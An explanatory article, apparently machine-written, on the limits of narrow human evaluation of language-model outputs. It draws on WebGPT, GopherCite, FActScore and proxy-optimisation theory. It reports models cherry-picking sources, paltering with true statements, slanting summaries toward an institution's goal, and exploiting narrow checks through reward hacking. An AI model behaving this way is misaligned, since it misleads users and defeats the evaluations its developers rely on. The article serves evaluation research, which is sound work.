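# Limits of human evaluation that checks only some properties of model outputs

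## What human evaluation is and why it is often narrowed to one property

In human evaluation of a language model, people called raters read and judge what the model writes. They score an output or pick the better of two, and developers use their verdicts to test and train models. Developers need raters because no program can compute whether the answer is good for much of what people ask of a model, such as explaining a diagnosis, summarising a novel or drafting a contract. Mathematics and programming are easier to evaluate because a program can often check the result.

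Reading answers takes time, and a long answer can be good or bad in many ways at once. So developers often ask raters about only one property, such as whether an answer's factual claims are accurate, even though they care about more than that. A model can do well on that property and still give answers that mislead, stray from the question or leave out what matters most.

### What happens to a rater's verdict

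The simplest use of human evaluation is to measure a finished model. The developer has raters compare its answers with someone else's and reports the result. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) did this in *WebGPT* with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained to search the web and write answers with quoted references. Raters preferred the model's answers 56% of the time over answers written by the people who had demonstrated browsing to it. This percentage is called a win rate, and 50% would have meant parity.

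Verdicts can also go into a reward model, a second model that learns to predict them. Nakano and colleagues collected about 21,500 comparisons at roughly ten minutes each, which comes to some 3,600 hours of paid reading. From about 16,000 of these they trained a reward model that takes in a question and an answer with its references and returns a single number. The scale of that number has an exact meaning. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the reward model predicts that a rater will prefer A with probability

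P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A))

Equal scores therefore mean that each answer has an even chance of being preferred, and a lead of one point raises that chance to about 73%. Developers use reward models because they cost less than human raters and can score any number of answers that no person has read. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes them as cheap approximations of an expensive signal. A reward model learns to predict only the kind of judgement the raters were asked to make, so if they judged only accuracy, it predicts only judgements of accuracy.

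A developer can use a reward model to choose among answers. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers to the same question, the reward model scores each, and the user gets the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (2025) points out that this does not change the language model's weights. In the WebGPT experiments, raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time.

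Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the model itself. The model repeatedly generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure, usually called RLHF, in three steps: train a model that can follow instructions, collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, then optimise the instruction-following model against the reward model. RLHF dominated the field when ChatGPT appeared. It is now one part of a longer training process that also includes reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can verify the answer.

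Developers also pay people to write some good answers for the model to imitate. But Shah and colleagues note that rating an answer is easier, faster and cheaper than writing one, and that a comparison carries information a single example lacks. Reinforcement learning is not always the more effective way to use the ratings. In WebGPT, the model trained with reinforcement learning had a 58% win rate over the model without it, compared with 68% for best-of-64, and combining the two methods added little.

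### Properties, overall quality and partial checks

A property is one aspect of an output that a rater can judge separately, such as factual accuracy, relevance, completeness or fluency. Overall quality is how well the output serves its purpose, taking into account every property that matters. No standard list of properties exists. *Assessing Quality of Experience in Natural Language Generation of German Text* (2026) notes that terms and procedures vary considerably between studies, so two evaluations that both report "coherence" may have measured different things.

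Evaluations differ in how much of this they ask raters to judge. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) evaluated GopherCite, a DeepMind model that attaches a quotation to its answers. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible (a reasonable, on-topic reply) and whether it was supported (the quotation was enough to convince them of the whole answer). A supported claim can still be false if the source is wrong. Raters then said which of two answers they preferred. The task in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) was much smaller. Raters judged single sentences, and the researchers reduced each rating to accurate or inaccurate, counting "unsupported" and "disputed" as inaccurate.

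A partial check is an evaluation that looks at some properties or some parts of an output and not the rest. On a strict reading almost every evaluation is partial, so it helps to know what kind of gap one is dealing with. Suppose someone asks a model whether ibuprofen is safe alongside their blood pressure tablets, and the model writes 900 words containing forty factual claims, with quotations from five medical web pages. A check of this answer can be partial in four ways:

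- It covers one property: the rater confirms that all forty claims are accurate, and nobody asks whether the answer mentioned the risk to the kidneys.
- It uses a stand-in for that property: the developer wants to know whether the claims are true, and the rater records whether each has a citation that backs it.
- It looks at a sample of the output: the rater verifies ten of the forty claims.
- It rests on evidence the model chose to show: the rater compares every claim with the five quoted pages and never sees a sixth page that contradicts them.

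Sampling is the least harmful of these, provided the sample is random, because chance alone decides what goes unread and reading more reduces the error. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on long summaries that raters had judged clause by clause. Scores from a random half of the clauses ranked the summaries in a similar order to scores from the full set (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 is an identical order). However, raters' scores diverged more as the share of clauses fell.

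A sample that is not random can bias the score. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that the later parts of model-written biographies were markedly less accurate than the openings, so a rater who checks only the first paragraph will report too high a score. Even a random sample will consist mostly of side points. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, sorted 1,913 claims from model answers by their importance to the question and found that only a quarter answered it directly.

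Checking the same property more times does not cover the properties left unchecked. If ten more raters checked the ibuprofen answer only for accuracy, the missing kidney warning would still go unexamined.

Real evaluations usually combine several gaps. *FActScore* splits an answer into short statements of one fact each and reports factual precision, the share of statements that a trusted source supports. The score does not measure completeness and uses agreement with Wikipedia as a proxy for truth, but the model does not choose the evidence that the rater consults. Niwa and colleagues also prevented the model from choosing the evidence, by fixing a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains before anyone searched. In WebGPT, by contrast, raters judged support using references that the model itself had collected.

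### The case for asking less

Nakano and colleagues at OpenAI defended that last arrangement. They argue that judging whether an arbitrary claim is true is very hard, because claims in a long answer can be technical, subjective or vague, and checking them often takes expertise even with a search engine. Judging whether a passage supports a claim mostly takes careful reading, so an ordinary educated person can do it and is more likely to get it right.

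Instructions for a narrow check are also easier to write. In WebGPT, the rater read the first answer and its references, rated how trustworthy the sources were, marked each claim for its level of support and its relevance, and then did the same for the second answer. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it or if it was common knowledge. The instructions did not require independent research, which Nakano and colleagues thought would have been "difficult and subjective". Raters who research the same claim separately may find different pages and reach different verdicts in good faith. They have less to disagree about when they judge from the same passage, and when raters agree, a developer needs fewer verdicts to train a reward model.

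WebGPT's raters agreed with one another 73% of the time, but that figure concerns the choice between two whole answers and does not isolate the effect of the references. *LongEval* provides better evidence of how much narrowing an evaluation improves agreement. Its raters judged whether summaries were faithful to their source documents, either by scoring the whole summary or by giving a yes or no to each clause. On a 100-point scale, the average spread between raters was 14.0 points for whole summaries and 7.8 for clauses, and both methods ranked the competing systems in the same order. Raters judged the same property either way, so the experiment shows the value of small, definite questions but did not test the effect of dropping properties. In *FActScore*, raters labelled single facts against Wikipedia and agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the model.

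References help readers as well as raters. Someone who receives a WebGPT answer can use its sources to judge it for themselves, which they could not do if it cited nothing. Menick and colleagues went further and made the model quote the exact sentences it relied on, since checking a quotation takes less effort than searching a whole page for the relevant line.

Asking raters which answer is better overall does not guarantee that they will consider every property. Nakano and colleagues observe that when raters get only minimal instructions, it becomes harder to know what criteria they are using. A rater who says "A is better" may have weighed accuracy, completeness and tone, or may have liked the confident opening. If the developer asks about only one property, it is at least clear what the rater's verdict means.

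WebGPT combined a narrow check with a broad one. Raters marked claims to inform a final verdict on overall usefulness, and the developers trained on that verdict alone. They acknowledged that the method still had a weakness, because a model that supplies its own references has an incentive to cherry-pick convincing ones.

Cost is another reason to narrow an evaluation. Min and colleagues paid freelancers $15 to $25 an hour to check model-written biographies against Wikipedia, at a cost of $4 per biography. The biographies were roughly 110 to 155 words long and contained roughly 26 to 41 facts each. Most had only one checker, and a model had already done a first split into facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, cite the $4 estimate as the reason their study of factual accuracy has no human validation.

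That estimate now looks like the low end. Niwa and colleagues had three professionals check every claim against up to ten web pages and label its importance, which cost $7.50 and took nine minutes per claim. Evaluating 170 answers this way cost $14,632, or about $86 each. The difference comes mostly from using three people per claim and a wider range of sources, both of which a careful evaluator would want.

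Human checking costs even more during training. The training run that Chen and colleagues describe used about 3,900 questions with four answers to each, for a model that is small by current standards. Checking those answers by hand for factual accuracy alone would have cost around $63,000 at the lower price and $1.3 million at the higher, and each batch of answers would have had to wait for raters.

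Some outputs are too expensive to evaluate fully. Shah and colleagues give the example of a legal contract of several thousand pages, which expert lawyers would need a very long time to judge even once. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the more general point that raters may have everything they need to evaluate an output in principle and still be unable to do it in practice. Developers and researchers in that position often do no human evaluation. Krishna and colleagues surveyed 162 papers on long-form summarisation and found that 73% included no human evaluation of long summaries. A narrow check should be compared with no human evaluation, as well as with a full evaluation that would not have been funded.

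### Measuring with a check and training on it

All of this supports using narrow checks to measure model outputs, but it does not necessarily support using one as a training target, even if the raters, instructions and price stay the same.

Min and colleagues scored biographies that ChatGPT had already written and found a factual precision of 58%. The score measured accuracy and, to a small extent, relevance, since facts that raters marked as irrelevant counted against it. The score left out completeness but had no effect on it, because it played no part in how ChatGPT wrote the biographies. If a developer trains a model to raise the same score, training favours any change in the writing that raises it, including changes that damage a property nobody is scoring. When Chen and colleagues rewarded a model for factual precision alone, precision rose sharply, but the model's win rate against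 the original fell below 50%.

Best-of-n falls between the two because it selects answers by their score but doesn't change the model. A larger n makes it easier to find outputs that exploit the reward model's errors, according to a statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A developer who scores thirty versions of a model on one narrow check and releases the highest-scoring one has done much the same thing, even if they only planned to measure the models.

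## Saying what a passed check proves: supported, true and not misleading

When a developer reports that 80% of a model's answers passed a check, it means that raters said yes to a particular question for 80% of the answers. What this proves depends on how the question was worded and what the raters were shown. GopherCite is a good example because Menick and colleagues published their full instructions to raters and had people judge one set of answers in two different ways.

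### Two questions about one quotation

GopherCite sends the user's question unchanged to Google Search and reads the pages it returns. It writes several candidate answers, each with one quotation, and a reward model picks the best. The software only lets the model quote text that appears on the page, so the model cannot invent a quotation. People have to judge whether the quotation supports the answer.

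Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported. For an answer to count as supported, the instructions required the quotation to be "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true". An answer failed if the rater needed any further information to be convinced, or happened to know that it was false.

The instructions made "supported" much narrower than a test of truth, though it is easy to mistake for one because its definition mentions truth. Raters were told not to use a search engine. They saw the title of the quoted page but not its web address, because the researchers wanted them to judge the evidence in isolation. The instructions also described every quotation as coming from Wikipedia and told raters to assume that Wikipedia is always correct, although GopherCite quoted from the wider web too. Raters could therefore reject a false answer only if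 they already knew it was false or noticed something wrong in the quotation.

The raters were people in the UK with English as their first language and at least an undergraduate degree. In the first round of selection, 100 such people rated 20 pairs of answers that the researchers had already rated. The 24 who agreed with the researchers at least 85% of the time joined a permanent pool, which grew to 113 in later rounds. Selecting raters this way makes their verdicts more consistent, but it also favors people who interpret the instructions as the researchers do and overlook the same things.

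The best version of GopherCite gave answers that were both supported and plausible for 80% of 115 short factual questions from the Natural Questions dataset. The dataset's own reference answers scored 83.5%. On 121 questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, the best score was 67%. For ELI5, Menick and colleagues used a wider pool of raters and kept only questions whose top Reddit answer linked to a source. They acknowledge that this filter made the questions better posed and easier to answer with support. When GopherCite could decline the roughly 30% of questions where its reward model scored its answers lowest, the pass rates on the questions it answered rose to about 90% for Natural Questions and 80% for ELI5.

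The check does measure whether a quotation supports an answer, not just whether one is present. When the researchers paired correct answers with a random sentence from the right Wikipedia article, raters passed only 3.5% of them.

### The same answers without their quotations

Menick and colleagues then tried GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that some people get wrong because of a common misconception. For one set of ratings, raters applied the usual check. For the other, they saw the answer without its quotation, next to the benchmark's lists of correct and incorrect answers. They judged whether the answer was informative and whether it was truthful, meaning literally true of the real world.

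| Share of answers rated | GopherCite | Gopher, without citations |
|---|---|---|
| Supported and plausible | 59.3% | not measured |
| Truthful | 22.4% | 31.0% |
| Informative | 96.9% | 82.2% |
| Truthful and informative | 22.2% | 21.2% |

Both checks covered the same GopherCite answers. Since 59.3% passed the usual check and only 22.4% were truthful, at least 36.9% of all answers, or about 62% of those that passed, passed without being truthful. TruthfulQA is designed to elicit false answers from models, so the rate should be far lower on ordinary questions, but the usual check gave little indication that most of the answers were false.

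GopherCite and Gopher, the model it was built from, gave truthful and informative answers about equally often, so the citations made almost no difference to truth in either direction. Gopher's score for truthfulness alone was higher, at 31.0%, mostly because the benchmark counts a non-answer such as "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative. Subtracting the last row of the table from the truthful row shows that 9.8% of Gopher's answers were of this kind, against 0.2% of those from GopherCite, which always tries to answer.

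WebGPT did better on the same benchmark. Its answers were truthful 75% of the time and both truthful and informative 54% of the time, ahead of the GPT-3 models it was built from. Nakano and colleagues attribute this to a preference for reliable sources, which came partly from Bing's filtering and partly from their instructions to raters. GopherCite's raters had no web address to help them judge a source. The two projects differ in too many other ways to show that this caused the gap, but the comparison suggests that raters should judge the source as well as the quotation.

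### How a supported answer comes out false

When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a passage about the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and quoted a description of the novel *Fahrenheit 451*. Raters passed both answers as supported and plausible, although their comments suggest they could see that neither was literally true. The quotations are genuine and the sources are sound, but the passages are about an advertising slogan and a fictional world. Menick and colleagues say their training data did not deal with such cases, so the problem did not come up when they checked the quality of the ratings.

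When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, GopherCite answered that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted a matching claim from a page of strawberry trivia. Raters marked this answer as supported but not plausible, since it repeats the question instead of answering it. The answer would have passed if they had judged only whether it was supported.

The Red Bull answer also shows a problem with requiring quotations. Hardly anyone has written that Red Bull does not make people grow wings, because it is obvious. A model that must quote a source can easily find the slogan but has nothing to quote for the true answer. GopherCite did correctly answer that people use all of their brain, because the myth that they use only 10% is popular enough that someone has published a rebuttal.

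The check also errs by rejecting true claims that no short quotation could establish. Menick and colleagues give the example that no US president was an AI researcher, which would take a list of every president's occupations to prove. A statistic about how many Wikipedia articles contain a certain word has the same problem. GopherCite could use only one quotation per answer, so it also struggled with claims that follow from two facts found in different places.

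Unreliable sources are a more familiar cause of error. WebGPT once answered that you can make a wish come true by the power of thought, and quoted a source for it. Restricting a model to a list of trusted sites would not fully solve this, since even Wikipedia contains errors and no list covers every subject.

A misleading answer can pass a check even when the check requires several sources. Dunn, in *Improving Human Evaluation of Factual Accuracy in Language Models*, a student research report from the University of Chicago, tried increasingly strict rules on misleading answers written to defeat them. The strictest rule required several reputable sources from the model and another that the rater had found independently. The claim that scientists have conclusively shown precognition to exist still passed, with at least indirect support from a Canadian news article, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*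 and books by academics. Dunn suspects that believers use the word "precognition" more than sceptics do, which would skew search results towards sources that support the claim. Dunn counted any source that could reasonably be read as supporting the claim, so the test shows that the rule can fail but does not measure how often it would.

A model can cherry-pick even when every source is reliable. For example, it might cite a real study and omit several that failed to replicate it. GopherCite could read thousands of words from a page before choosing a quotation, but the rater saw only the quotation. Menick and colleagues deliberately limited the reward model to the same view, so neither could penalize an answer for leaving out other evidence. As a possible remedy, they suggest debate, in which a second model looks for quotations against the claim. Cherry-picking is especially easy on contentious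 questions, because a model can nearly always find someone to quote for one side and then present that side's view as fact.

An answer can also go wrong by accepting a false assumption in the question. Nakano and colleagues report that WebGPT usually accepted what questions assumed. They took 20 conspiracy theories and misconceptions and asked about each one sceptically, neutrally and as if it were true ("Why did the government fake the moon landing?"). Questions that assumed the belief was true tended to get more inaccurate answers, though the experiment was too small to be conclusive. The models still refuted the beliefs more often than they endorsed them.

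The answer itself can also introduce the assumption. When the researchers asked a WebGPT model 64 times what a wedding looks like, 20 answers mentioned America and only four focused on another named culture. Each sentence in such an answer may be well supported. A rater who checks claims one at a time will miss the assumption, because no single claim states it.

### True statements that mislead

An answer can be true in every sentence and still leave the reader believing something false. Using true statements to mislead is called paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant that says a fund has historically shown strong returns but omits its high risks. An answer can also mislead through emphasis, by describing the returns at length and the risks only briefly. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a review of deception benchmarks, notes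 that these benchmarks overwhelmingly test for fabrication.

In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) measured how much models slant true information. They wrote 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product, and supplied three facts in favour and three against. Each of 12 models or model settings summarised the facts twice, first with neutral instructions and then in a role at an institution that wanted a particular outcome, such as more customers or more students. The models were not told to mislead anyone.

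The models hardly left anything out. Even with an institutional goal, they included 98.9% of the favourable facts and 98.5% of the unfavourable ones. What changed was the presentation:

- **Order.** Favourable facts moved ahead of unfavourable ones. Three facts on each side make nine possible pairs, and on average about one pair in nine changed order. The shift was statistically significant for 11 of the 12.
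- **Framing.** All 12 described the facts in terms that suited the institution better, for instance by calling a maximum cost "just $8,900".
- **Space.** Seven of the 12 gave significantly more of their words to the favourable facts.

A rater checking these summaries for either accuracy or omissions should pass nearly all of them, so adding a completeness check would not have caught the slant. The effect was strongest in media, workplace and finance scenarios and close to zero for most models in legal ones. Because a small language model did the scoring, the exact figures are less certain than the direction of the effect.

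Slanted text matters only if it changes what people believe. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this by having Americans discuss with GPT-4o a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. When the researchers told the model to argue for the theory, belief rose by 11.9 points on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment they also told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, and belief still rose by 4.55 points. An automated fact-checker rated 5.9% of the model's relevant claims false despite that instruction. But belief rose by about 5 points in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, so the remaining falsehoods do not seem to explain the effect.

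Costello and colleagues distinguish between local truth, which is the truth of each separate claim, and global truth, which is the truth of the conclusion those claims are meant to support. Passing a check of factual accuracy establishes only local truth.

The same experiment is also good evidence for checking accuracy. Telling the model to be truthful made it about two-thirds less persuasive when it promoted conspiracy theories, but it remained roughly as good at arguing people out of them. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it did not really try, and it often ended up arguing the other side once it began presenting accurate information. Misleading people is harder with true statements than with false ones, but clearly still possible.

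Liang and colleagues estimated how much different kinds of misleading language harmed users in a simulated shop, where an assistant helped people choose a product. They compared small Llama models before and after training on user satisfaction. Before training, paltering (misleading people with true statements) and claims without evidence did similar harm, lowering the user's outcome by an estimated 0.49 and 0.58 on the study's utility scale. After training, the estimated harm from paltering rose to 0.89, while the harm from claims without evidence stayed about the same. A factual check for claims without evidence would have missed paltering, which had become the more harmful of the two.

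Raters asked directly whether an answer is misleading disagree a great deal, so a single rater's opinion that it is "not misleading" is weak evidence. When Liang and colleagues asked people to identify paltering, empty rhetoric and similar faults, agreement was between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Majority verdicts were more useful, and a model judge matched them 70% to 90% of the time.

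### How well current citations support their claims

GopherCite guaranteed that its quotations were genuine and showed them to the rater, but current research assistants usually give only a link, so the reader has to find the relevant passage. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models on 130 research questions. Their software matched each sentence in a report to its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the sentence.

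For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% led to a relevant page. The pages supported the cited claims much less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. A reader who clicks a link and sees a real page on the right subject has made only a partial check, and for many of these models has learned almost nothing about whether the claim is supported.

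Onweller and colleagues tested their idea that models misattribute facts when they have too much material to combine. As the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of claims backed by the cited sources fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, but the links remained just as likely to work and to be relevant. They regard the result as strong evidence for their idea.

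These scores are probably somewhat harsh. A claim failed if the page contradicted it, did not mention it or left it uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage also counted as the source for every uncited sentence before it, including any it may not have been meant to support. The researchers reviewed only 50 to 100 of the judge's verdicts by hand.

Other evaluations give different figures. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites one benchmark on which citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search, and another on which the best system scored 65% for citation quality. *DeepTRACE* (2025) reports 40% to 68% for three search engines that write answers, and 79% for the best research agent it covers. No single rate describes "AI citations", because the questions, systems and scoring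 rules all differ. All of these evaluations found many claims that their sources did not support, except perhaps at the very top of the range.

Accurate citations would not rule out cherry-picking either. *DeepTRACE* also found that research agents gave one-sided answers at rates from 55% to 95%.

### Writing down what a pass certifies

The designers of a check can avoid much of this confusion by writing a short statement of what a pass means, preferably before they see any results. Readers deciding whether to trust a published score can write the same kind of statement from the instructions given to the evaluators.

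1. **Copy out the question.** Use the exact words that raters saw, along with anything the instructions told them to assume. "Accuracy" in a results table could mean true, supported by a citation or merely not contradicted.
2. **List the evidence and who chose it.** If the model chose it, a pass covers only what the model decided to show.
3. **Record the scoring rules.** Say whether raters judged whole answers or single claims, which sentences each citation covers, and how ties and "unsure" count.
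4. **Write a bad answer that would pass.** *DECOR* (2026), a method for auditing deceptive answers, suggests four kinds to try: one that leaves out or buries something important, one that states a falsehood, one that shifts away from the question, and one that hides its meaning in vague language or jargon. The check does not exclude any kind that gets through.
5. **Write a good answer that would fail.** A true claim that no short passage can establish is a good place to start.
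6. **Name the questions, raters and models behind the score.** A pass rate on filtered questions may not hold for the questions that users ask.

GopherCite's 80% might be stated this way. On 80% of 115 short factual questions, most of the raters who judged the best model's answer found it a reasonable reply and found one quotation, chosen by the model, enough to convince them of it. The raters did no research of their own. A pass does not show that the source is right, that other sources agree with it, or that the answer includes everything the reader needs to know.

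## What optimisation does to properties that are not checked

Training a model to score higher on a narrow check can damage the properties that nobody scores. Economists developed much of the theory behind this while studying how employers should pay people whose work they can only partly measure.

### Paying for the part that can be measured

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought teachers would work harder, while opponents thought they would neglect what the tests left out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. Most earlier models gave the worker a single task, so they could not represent this dispute. When a worker has two tasks, a bonus affects how they divide their effort between the tasks as well as how hard they work.

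Suppose a teacher divides effort between basic skills (task 1), which a test measures, and higher-order thinking (task 2), which nothing measures. The school pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured performance. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's solution, the best bonus has the same sign as

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are what the school gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ is the amount by which effort on one task raises the teacher's cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is the amount by which effort on task 2 raises the cost of further effort on task 2. If the tasks compete for the same hours (economists call these substitutes), C₁₂ is positive and the bonus should be smaller. If they are also equally valuable and only total effort matters to the teacher, C₁₂ equals C₂₂ and the best bonus is zero. But if work on one task makes the other easier (complements), C₁₂ is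 negative and the bonus should be larger.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but cannot measure attention to detail, and the job is worthless without some of it. Any bonus for punctuality leads the builder to focus entirely on finishing on time, so the best contract is a fixed wage. This result depends on the assumption that people will do some work without a bonus and divide it as the employer asks.

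A language model has no such taste for work, but it starts reinforcement learning with habits from earlier training, some of them good. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model acts much like a weak bonus, because it preserves some of the behaviour that nobody scores.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest giving the measurable and unmeasurable tasks to different people and, when it is hard to reward workers for doing the right thing, restricting what they may do. GopherCite's block on invented quotations was a restriction of this kind, so the developers did not need to reward the model for quoting accurately.

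### Leaving attributes out of the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask what happens when an agent keeps optimising an objective that omits some of what people care about. Their model has four parts:

- **Attributes.** A state of the world s has L attributes, s₁ to s_L. Each has a floor bᵢ, the lowest value it can take.
- **True utility.** U(s) rises with every attribute.
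- **A proxy.** The agent maximises a function that rises with J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and does not depend on the rest.
- **A resource constraint.** The agent can reach only states where C(s) ≤ 0. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, more of one attribute means less of another.

For a language model, the attributes could be accuracy, relevance and completeness, and the resource could be the length of an answer or the computation used to write it.

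Theorem 1 states that if the agent's optimisation settles at some state s\*, then every attribute k that the proxy omits ends at its floor, s\*ₖ = bₖ. To see why, suppose an omitted attribute ended above its floor. The agent could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without affecting the proxy, and use them to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. The proxy would rise, so the optimisation could not have settled at s\*.

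Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when the attributes are equal (5, 5, 5, 5). If the proxy includes only the first two attributes, and no attribute can fall below zero, the system ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0). The proxy is then 41% higher than at the even split, but utility is 14.1, which is 29% lower. Optimising a proxy with three attributes would give a utility of 17.3, and optimising a proxy with one would give 10.

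Optimising the same proxy can raise utility before lowering it. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, and a utility of 16. As the agent raises the first two attributes at the expense of the others, utility climbs to 20 at the even split, then falls to 14.1. The proxy rises throughout, so a developer who watches only the proxy cannot tell when to stop.

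### How bad the result can get

Theorem 2 concerns unlimited losses. Its condition is that for every number u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact. Loosely, this means that if you move far enough in any direction, you reach a state that is either unaffordable or worse than u. When the condition holds, then for any level of utility u, however low, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually takes utility down to u or below, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. The theorem also runs the other way: if the condition fails, this guarantee fails too.

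A low floor is necessary but does not by itself make losses unlimited. In the recommendation example, utility stops at 14.1, and a floor of −100 would not change that. Because the constraint uses squares, a diversity of −5 uses as much of the limit as +5, so the agent gains nothing by going below zero. An example with unlimited losses would need a constraint function that keeps decreasing as an attribute falls.

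Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example in which utility is the sum of two attributes, x and y, and the agent must satisfy 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Utility is highest, at 6.64, when both attributes are about 3.32. If the agent maximises x alone and y cannot fall below zero, x and utility both end at 4.25. If y can fall to −10, x ends at 4.32 and utility at −5.7. If y can fall to −100, x is still about 4.32 and utility is about −95.7. Lowering y from −10 to −100 barely increases x, but the agent still does it because the proxy omits y, so any increase in x counts as a gain.

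Unchecked properties differ in how much harm they can do at their worst. A completely irrelevant answer is usually no worse than no answer, but misleading medical advice can do far more damage than no advice. Evaluators therefore have reason to consider how much harm each unchecked property could do, as well as how likely it is to deteriorate.

Neth argues that Theorem 2 is a poor account of when proxies fail. A floor can prevent the loss, and the theorem's condition rules out any utility function with a limit to how bad things can get, although proxies can fail with such functions too. Neth proposes a simpler test, Actual Balance, which holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every reachable state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. Theorem 1 then implies that optimisation run to its end leaves things worse than at the start. The recommendation example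 passes the test if it starts at the even split, because utility is 20 there and no state with zero diversity exceeds 17.3.

### Including everything with the wrong weights

Adding the missing attributes to the proxy helps only if their weights are roughly right. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) study proxies that rise with every attribute people care about but trade them off differently than people do. An agent optimising such a proxy ends up on the frontier, the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. They prove that if any state on the frontier has utility η or less, some proxy of this kind leads to an outcome with utility η or less.

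If the proxy in the recommendation example includes all four attributes but weights revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, the agent ends at about (9.85, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99). Its utility is 12.8, lower than the 14.1 from a proxy that weighted two attributes equally and omitted the other two. Cross and colleagues stress that their theorem shows only that bad proxies exist, not how likely training is to produce one.

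Rewarding a stand-in can also go wrong when the stand-in leads to the real goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) describe an agent that must pass through a mildly costly state to reach a goal with a large reward, and must then usually wait a long time before trying again. If the proxy gives the intermediate state even a twentieth of the goal's reward, and the wait is long enough, the best strategy under the proxy is to stay in the intermediate state forever, which earns the worst possible average true reward. This is possible because the agent cannot reach the goal often but can repeat the intermediate step freely, even though that step is worth little. Citations may be similarly easy to repeat, since a model can often add another one without making the answer any truer.

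### When only some of the motivation comes from the check

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's agent responds to nothing except the proxy. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, let the agent respond partly to the evaluation and partly to what the developer really values. The agent has a fixed budget of effort to divide among N properties, of which the evaluation covers K. Each property improves with effort, but with diminishing returns. The agent acts as if it valued each property i by an effective weight:

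- checked: w̃ᵢ = λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
- unchecked: w̃ᵢ = (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here wᵢ is the developer's true weight on the property, rᵢ is the weight in the evaluation, and λ is the share of the agent's behaviour that comes from the evaluation. The distortion index is Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ / wᵢ. It equals 1 − λ for every unchecked property and is higher for every checked one.

Proposition 1 compares the agent's division of effort with the one the developer would choose. If λ is between 0 and 1 and the evaluation omits at least one property, the agent puts no more effort into any unchecked property than the developer would choose, and the total value is lower than under the developer's division.

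In a simple example, two properties are equally valued, and the evaluation rewards only the first, at its true weight (r₁ = w₁ = w₂ = 1). Each property's quality is the square root of the effort spent on it, and the total effort is 100 units. Effort is then divided in proportion to the squares of the effective weights. At λ = 0.5 these weights are 1 and 0.5, so the first property gets 80 units and the second gets 20.

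| Share of motivation from the check (λ) | Effort on checked / unchecked property | Quality of unchecked property | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 / 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 0.5 | 80 / 20 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 0.9 | 99 / 1 | 1.0 | 10.9 |
| 1 | 100 / 0 | 0 | 10.0 |

At λ = 0.5 the total falls by only 5%, but the unchecked property loses 37% of its quality. An average over all properties could make this loss look harmless, but a user who needed the unchecked property would notice it. The damage grows quickly as λ rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

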